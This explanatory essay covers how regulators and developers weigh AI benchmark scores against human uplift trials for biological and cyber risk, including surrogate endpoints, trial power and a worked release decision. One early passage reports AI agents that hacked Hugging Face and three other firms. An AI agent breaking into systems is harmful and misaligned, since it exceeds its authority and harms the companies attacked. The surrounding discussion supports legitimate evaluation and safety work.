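The Commission's own biology tests will probably be mostly benchmarks. SecureBio (2026) announced a three-year contract, as part of a consortium, to supply the Virology Capabilities Test, develop new evaluations and measure how well human experts do on them. The announcement doesn't mention an uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the whole tender at €9.08 million for six lots, an average of about €1.5 million each. One trial at the Boston price of $1.9 million would use up roughly the budget of an average lot.

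Christoph says that the unit overseeing the most advanced models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer.

The first enforcement cases may reveal little about how the Commission weighs benchmarks against trials. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Those cases concern real break-ins, so the Commission won't need to infer the danger from a test score.

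### Secret tests in the United States and public ones in the UK

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

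Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the tests behind that decision as classified benchmarks administered by the NSA, so outsiders can't check whether the scores predict what people or agents can do. Developers may not learn much about the tests either. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, warns that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard.

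The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate government body, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among CAISI's main concerns. A 30-day window suits the NSA's benchmarks and agent-only cyber tests better than a new human trial.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. As passed in September 2025, the law requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. Developers choose their own tests, but the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that honestly described both a high benchmark score and an uplift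 trial with a null result could apparently rely on either.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but doesn't license them, and it has no regulation to enforce. It pays for both proxy benchmarks and human uplift trials. Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities between October 2024 and March 2025. AISI also commissioned RAND's trial of people using chatbots for cyberattacks. It can publish conflicting results without choosing between them, because no model's release depends on its decision.

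| | Must developers provide evidence? | Rule for conflicting evidence | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Yes, but they choose the methods | None | Developer justifies the release; Commission justifies a fine |
| **US executive order** | No, the framework is voluntary | None made public | Not stated; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| **California** | Large developers publish summaries | None | State must prove a violation |
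| **UK** | No | None | None, because AISI doesn't approve releases |

### What a regulator needs before comparing results

A regulator can't tell whether two results conflict without knowing how the testers got them. STREAM, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers the threat a test relates to, the questions and how they are marked, elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline and the interpretation. A complete report identifies the exact model version and the safeguards that were active, and gives the number of runs and the score's uncertainty.

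The items on interpretation matter most when evidence conflicts. Developers should state in advance which results would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. They should also report how much time they had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about them. These details would help a regulator notice if a company changed its standard after seeing an inconvenient score.

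STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a badly designed benchmark. Its main checklist also doesn't cover human trials, for which McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary guidance.

A working group convened by NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, is working on the wider problem of how to compare different kinds of evidence. It brings together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, who discuss only public information and don't certify models. NTI points out that even a setting such as reasoning effort ("high" instead of "max") can change a model's score, and that testers don't always report it. Full reporting can explain such differences, but it can't prove that two tests measure the same ability.

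The table applies this kind of comparison to the two results from 2025 that seemed to conflict.

| | o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test | Boston laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| **What was tested** | One model alone | Novices using any of several models |
| **Task** | Troubleshooting questions that exclude general molecular biology | Laboratory work, including DNA cloning |
| **Who asked the questions** | Virologists | Novices |
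| **Comparison** | Virologists working in their specialties | Novices with only the internet |
| **Precision** | 322 questions | About a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success |

Both results could be correct, because they measure different things. A regulator would have a stronger case that they conflict if the same model had done well on the decisions the trial required, and a large trial had then ruled out a useful gain.

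NTI's group also plans an exercise in which its members use the same finding to decide on safeguards and release. If they disagree, the organisers will try to find out whether the members interpreted the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or applied different thresholds. More testing could resolve the first kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept.

### Should regulators require a trial before release?

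A compulsory trial would prevent developers from relying only on the tests they find convenient. It could also catch models that score low on benchmarks but still help people with dangerous tasks.

Organisers could prepare the laboratory and recruit participants before a model was ready, but eight weeks of sessions, as in Boston, would still delay its release considerably. Legitimate users would go without its benefits in the meantime. For cyberattacks, a quick test of an AI agent working alone would often make the wait unnecessary.

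Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The Boston trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that price, a trial with 350 people per arm would cost about $8.7 million and have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The actual cost should be lower because most of the expense is fixed. A leading developer can afford this, but a start-up might not be able to. The law would also have to set a minimum statistical power to stop companies from running very small trials.

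The EU code lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. They still have to assess the risk, which is right because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. Governments could reduce the burden further by paying for shared trials that test several companies' models.

A narrower requirement would avoid much of the delay. A developer whose model outscored experts could release it without a trial if it applied strong safeguards. If it wanted to release the model without them, arguing that high scores don't mean real help for attackers, it would first have to pay for a trial large enough to rule out a harmful gain.

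This rule would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. A high benchmark score would in effect require these developers to run a trial, and small ones might need public funding to do so. There is still a good case for the stricter treatment, because an open-weight release is permanent. The rule would also miss models that score low but give users uplift, unless regulators selected some low-scoring models for trials.

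## Settling a conflict between a benchmark and a trial

When a model scores high on a benchmark but gives no significant uplift in a trial, its developer has to decide on safeguards before knowing why the results differ. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking, for any safety test, what the testers measured and what claims the result supports. For a conflict between a benchmark and a trial, those questions lead to five checks, some of which take only days.

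### Five checks, from access to a rerun

The benchmark and the trial may have tested different models, or the same model with different tools, safeguards or computation. In the Boston laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words), so some people in the AI arm had hardly any help. In RAND's cyberattack trial, half of the people with AI ran into refusals, whereas benchmark testers often switch safeguards off. Successive versions of a model can also differ in what they refuse. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a researcher put the same harmless question about clinical samples to several models, and Claude Opus 5 answered it while Opus 5.5 refused.

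If the benchmark and the trial gave different access to the model, their results may not conflict, and the developer should rely on the test whose access was closer to what an attacker would have. A null result from a trial with safeguards switched on is no reason to remove them, because the safeguards may have caused that result.

A trial with the right model and access may still have been too small. If the upper limit of its confidence interval is above the smallest gain that would be harmful, the trial hasn't contradicted the benchmark, and the developer should keep the safeguards required at that benchmark score. This was true of the Boston trial if a doubling of the success rate is the smallest harmful gain. If the upper limit is below the smallest harmful gain, the trial ruled out a harmful effect for those people, tasks and models, and the developer needs to find out why the model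 scored so high on the benchmark.

A developer that counted only gains of fivefold or more as harmful would be accepting a large increase in risk, because the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold gain with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

When the benchmark score is low but the trial shows uplift, the developer should act on the trial result while looking for a fault in the benchmark. A low score doesn't disprove an improvement that people actually made, though a small trial may need repeating to check that the improvement wasn't luck.

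Transcripts and laboratory notebooks can show where participants failed, but only if organisers record conversations, searches and materials throughout the trial, as the Boston organisers did. Each kind of failure has a different implication for the next model.

| Where participants failed | What it implies |
|---|---|
| They never asked the model about the problem | People with more practice might get the help, so the null result may not last |
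| The model gave wrong advice | The benchmark missed this step, and a better model could remove the failure |
| The model was right, but they ignored or misunderstood it | The danger depends on the user's skill, and an agent that acts for the user could avoid the failure |
| They followed correct advice, but the practical work went wrong | Better answers alone won't help much, so the null result should last longest |

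Rodriguez and colleagues found many failures of the second kind in Boston, so the null result is weak evidence about models from 2026. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

The developer can then have the model do those steps alone. It should use the participants' own messages, since an expert's clearer wording would hide one of the main differences between the benchmark and the trial. It should also retest the model used in the trial, with both wordings. If that model does well with the expert's wording and badly with the participants' wording, the participants' questions were the problem.

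How many attempts a benchmark should allow depends on whether a user could recognise a correct answer. On a DNA design task, Reflection AI's Beam model passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82%, and solved each of the ten designs at least once in three tries. A novice who can't check a design would get a correct one about 82% of the time, but someone with checking software could get close to 100% by retrying. Reflection AI left out two attempts that ran out of time, and counting them as failures lowers the 82% to 77%.

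Performance on one step is also a poor guide to performance on another. In runs rechecked for *BenchBench-Cloning*, Gemini 4 Argon designed one plasmid (a ring of DNA) correctly four out of five times, while Kimi K3 failed at least four times on a different design. If a new model fails on the steps where the trial's model failed, the null result probably still applies to it, but if it succeeds on them, the developer can no longer rely on that result.

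The most direct way to settle the conflict is to rerun the trial's tasks with newer models and agents. This can be very cheap for computer tasks. For example, agents solved all of RAND's cyberattack challenges for less than $20. If an agent completes the whole task, the developer should treat the capability as present for that task, whatever the human trial found.

Laboratory tasks are harder to rerun without people, but robots can do some of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of a laboratory robot. The model wrote the robot's program, and researchers sequenced the resulting DNA to check the assembly. A person still prompted the model and took the photographs, but the test didn't depend on a novice's pipetting skills.

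If the task still needs people, researchers can compare an old model with a new one directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

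This design needs no group without AI, so it avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. But it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one. To estimate total uplift, researchers would have to multiply the result by the older model's uplift compared with internet access alone. The total would be at least as uncertain as the earlier trial's estimate, and the estimate from the Boston trial is very uncertain.

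### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio puts evidence about AI and biological risk on a ladder with four tiers:

1. theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the reasons past weapons programmes failed
2. tests of the model on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long agent tasks
3. uplift trials in a real laboratory
4. actual attacks and near-misses

SecureBio compares the second tier to experiments on cells, which drug companies run before testing a drug on people. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a chatbot, have no tier of their own. It sees them as a way to present evidence from other methods.

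Quality varies so much within each tier of the ladder that the ladder can't settle a conflict by itself. An agent test that involves redesigning a real pathogen's genome is much stronger evidence than a quiz on university virology. SecureBio considers a laboratory study of ten friends over a weekend hardly better than anecdote, and thinks the Boston trial is the only one so far that was large enough. A small trial that finds no uplift therefore shouldn't override a good set of benchmarks just because trials are on a higher tier.

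SecureBio proposes linking the second and third tiers by looking for *correlates of uplift*, inexpensive measures that researchers have shown to track trial results. The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that predicts whether a vaccine will prevent disease. Researchers would use a trial's records to list the points where the model's help made the difference between success and failure, then find or build benchmark tasks for those points. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another didn't, the benchmark should show the same difference. Larger gaps in scores should also correspond to larger gaps in uplift.

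SecureBio thinks a correlate would cost about a tenth as much as a trial, and a developer could use it before every release. Choosing the right DNA fragments is an obvious candidate, because wrong choices stopped many people in Boston and newer models choose better. But nobody has shown that people succeed more often with models that do better on this step. A commenter on SecureBio's post thought tracing failures to the model's advice was worthwhile but would take many assumptions.

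### What heart drugs showed about substitute measures

Medical researchers call a measure of this kind a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate, such as blood pressure, is quick to measure and stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as death. Some surrogates work well. Many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks.

Others have failed badly. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recounts that in the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for them. Many thought the benefit was so obvious that giving some patients a placebo would be unethical.

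The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned more than 2,000 heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats to a placebo or a drug that suppressed those beats. In August 1989 its preliminary results showed that patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. The US National Academies list CAST as the first study to test a substitute endpoint and find that patients did worse even though the substitute had improved.

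Irregular beats really did predict death, but that was not enough to make them a good test of a drug. In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter criterion. The treatment must affect the substitute, and the substitute must predict the outcome. In addition, once researchers know a patient's result on the substitute, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell them nothing more about the outcome:

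P(outcome | substitute, treatment) = P(outcome | substitute)

The heart drugs failed because they raised the risk of death in a way that a count of irregular beats didn't reflect.

For AI, the treatment is the model people use, the substitute is its benchmark score, and the outcome is whether they succeed. Prentice's criterion requires that two models with the same score give their users the same chance of success. Suppose a chatbot and an agent both score 60%, but 8% of novices succeed with the chatbot and 30% with the agent. The benchmark fails the criterion because the type of model affects users' success even when the score is the same. Differences in refusals or in how clearly a model explains itself could also cause the benchmark to fail.

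CAST also suggests caution when a developer alters a model to change its score. Across ordinary models, a higher virology score may well go with more uplift. But if a developer removes virology from a model's training data, the model's score may fall much further than the uplift it gives to someone who can look up the missing facts with a search engine. A correlate of uplift would therefore need to be validated again for models altered in this way.

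Validating a benchmark would take a series of trials with the same tasks and similar participants, using models with a wide range of scores, including weak ones. Before each trial, researchers would publish the uplift they expected from the benchmark score, then compare it with the result. The Boston organisers chose their models because they had high benchmark scores. That was sensible for measuring danger, but testing only high-scoring models can't show whether uplift rises with the score.

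A handful of trials can't establish how benchmark scores relate to uplift. With five models and a correlation of 0.8 between score and uplift, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99, so there might be no relationship. With 20 models, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. The forecasting formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose combines several benchmarks, so it needs even more data. A formula with five benchmarks can fit any five trials perfectly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift.

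These calculations also treat each trial's uplift as exact, which it isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Uplift was 2.1 in the first and 1.5 in the second, apparently with the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The second trial also tested the newer Sonnet 4 and found uplift of 1.7. Uplift therefore varied more between the two trials of Sonnet 3.7 than between the two models in the second trial.

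The existing trials also differ in their tasks, participants and baselines, so pooling their results would mix the effects of those differences with differences between models. Because the trials stand in for real attacks, even a benchmark that predicted their results perfectly would be only an indirect measure of what happens in a real attack.

### When a trial result expires

In a post for METR that gives personal views, Luca Righetti proposes running trials about every six months, with benchmarks in between. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is staffing rather than money, and that people who can run a complicated study are especially hard to find. If decision-makers constantly needed evidence, a "continuous" trial could keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

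Even if a new trial started every six months, and each took eight months from first session to publication, roughly as in Boston, the newest published result would always concern models at least 8 to 14 months old, unless organisers added newer ones midway. Giving early results privately to developers and regulators would shorten the delay.

Positive results stay valid longer than null ones. Another reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that if one model gives people uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, and the only open question is whether its safeguards work. A null result doesn't rule out uplift from a successor, so a safety framework could have null results expire after, say, six months, or sooner if the developer releases a model that does clearly better on the steps where participants failed, or turns a chatbot into an agent.

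Righetti's plan applies only where developers can largely reverse a release, for example by tightening the filters on a model they run themselves. Even then, society would have faced a higher risk for a few months, which may be tolerable if misuse in that time is unlikely. Righetti accepts that the plan fails if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. The filters must also exist already. They probably took teams of engineers months to build, so Righetti wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

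Open-weight models don't meet the condition, because their developers can't recall them. A trial that found a danger six months after release could influence only the next release, so for these models the trial has to come before release.

Barrett and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different trigger in *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*. Developers would often run cheap public benchmarks while building a model, and move on to expensive private testing by experts if the model scored high. Barrett and colleagues also wanted researchers to first check that the two kinds of result were correlated across a range of models.

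A score-based trigger saves money when many models score low. It saves much less now that nearly every leading model beats the experts on virology questions, because almost every release would require the test. Expert testing also doesn't measure what novices can do with a model. Righetti's calendar avoids testing almost every release but could miss a jump in ability just after a trial. Developers could combine the two by holding trials on a schedule and bringing the next one forward if a new model does much better on known bottlenecks.

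### A worked decision

Suppose a company is about to release a biology agent on its own servers. The agent scores 60% on a virology benchmark, compared with 22% for experts. Six months ago, the company tested its previous chatbot on 400 novices, half of whom had only the internet. Forty people in the internet arm and 44 in the AI arm completed a DNA cloning task, a risk ratio of 1.1 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.6). The company had decided beforehand that a doubling of the completion rate would be harmful, and the trial ruled out an effect that large.

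The trial was large enough, but it tested a chatbot, so its result doesn't show that the agent is safe. If wrongly leaving out safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding them needlessly, the company needs them whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. A high benchmark score and an outdated trial can't show that the chance is lower than that. The company should release the agent only with filters on dangerous biology requests and monitoring for misuse. Biologists whose identity and work it has checked could have fuller access, so that the filters don't block legitimate research.

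The next test takes about a week. Notebooks from the trial show that 100 of the 200 people with the chatbot had used a workable DNA design, and 44 of those 100 succeeded. The chatbot alone also gets half of the participants' design questions right. The company gives the agent the same questions and forecasts the success rate of people who use it:

share of designs that are right × 0.44 = forecast success rate

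| Designs the agent gets right | Forecast success rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, like the chatbot | 22% | The agent shows no gain at this bottleneck. Keep the safeguards until a test of its other abilities, such as running laboratory robots, also finds no gain. |
| 95% | 42%, about twice the internet arm's 20% | Keep the safeguards and start a new trial now. |

The 42% is probably too high, because the people who found a workable design may have been more able than the rest. It is still high enough to justify a trial.

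Suppose the agent gets 95% right. The company runs the trial again with 200 people per arm, giving the AI arm the agent with its tools and without its filters. Before the trial starts, the company commits to relaxing the safeguards only if the upper confidence limit of the risk ratio is below 2. If 40 people again succeed with the internet, the company can relax the safeguards only if no more than 56 succeed with the agent.

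If the agent doesn't help, the trial has about a 93% chance of meeting that condition. If the agent raises the true success rate from 20% to 28%, the chance is only about 50%, so the company might keep the safeguards even though the gain is below the level it had defined as harmful.

A result that meets the condition would justify relaxing only the filters on cloning questions, because the trial tested nothing else. The company would restore the filters if a later model did clearly better on the task, or if six months passed without a new trial. Before publishing the agent's weights, the company would have to wait for the result and test the other main steps as well.
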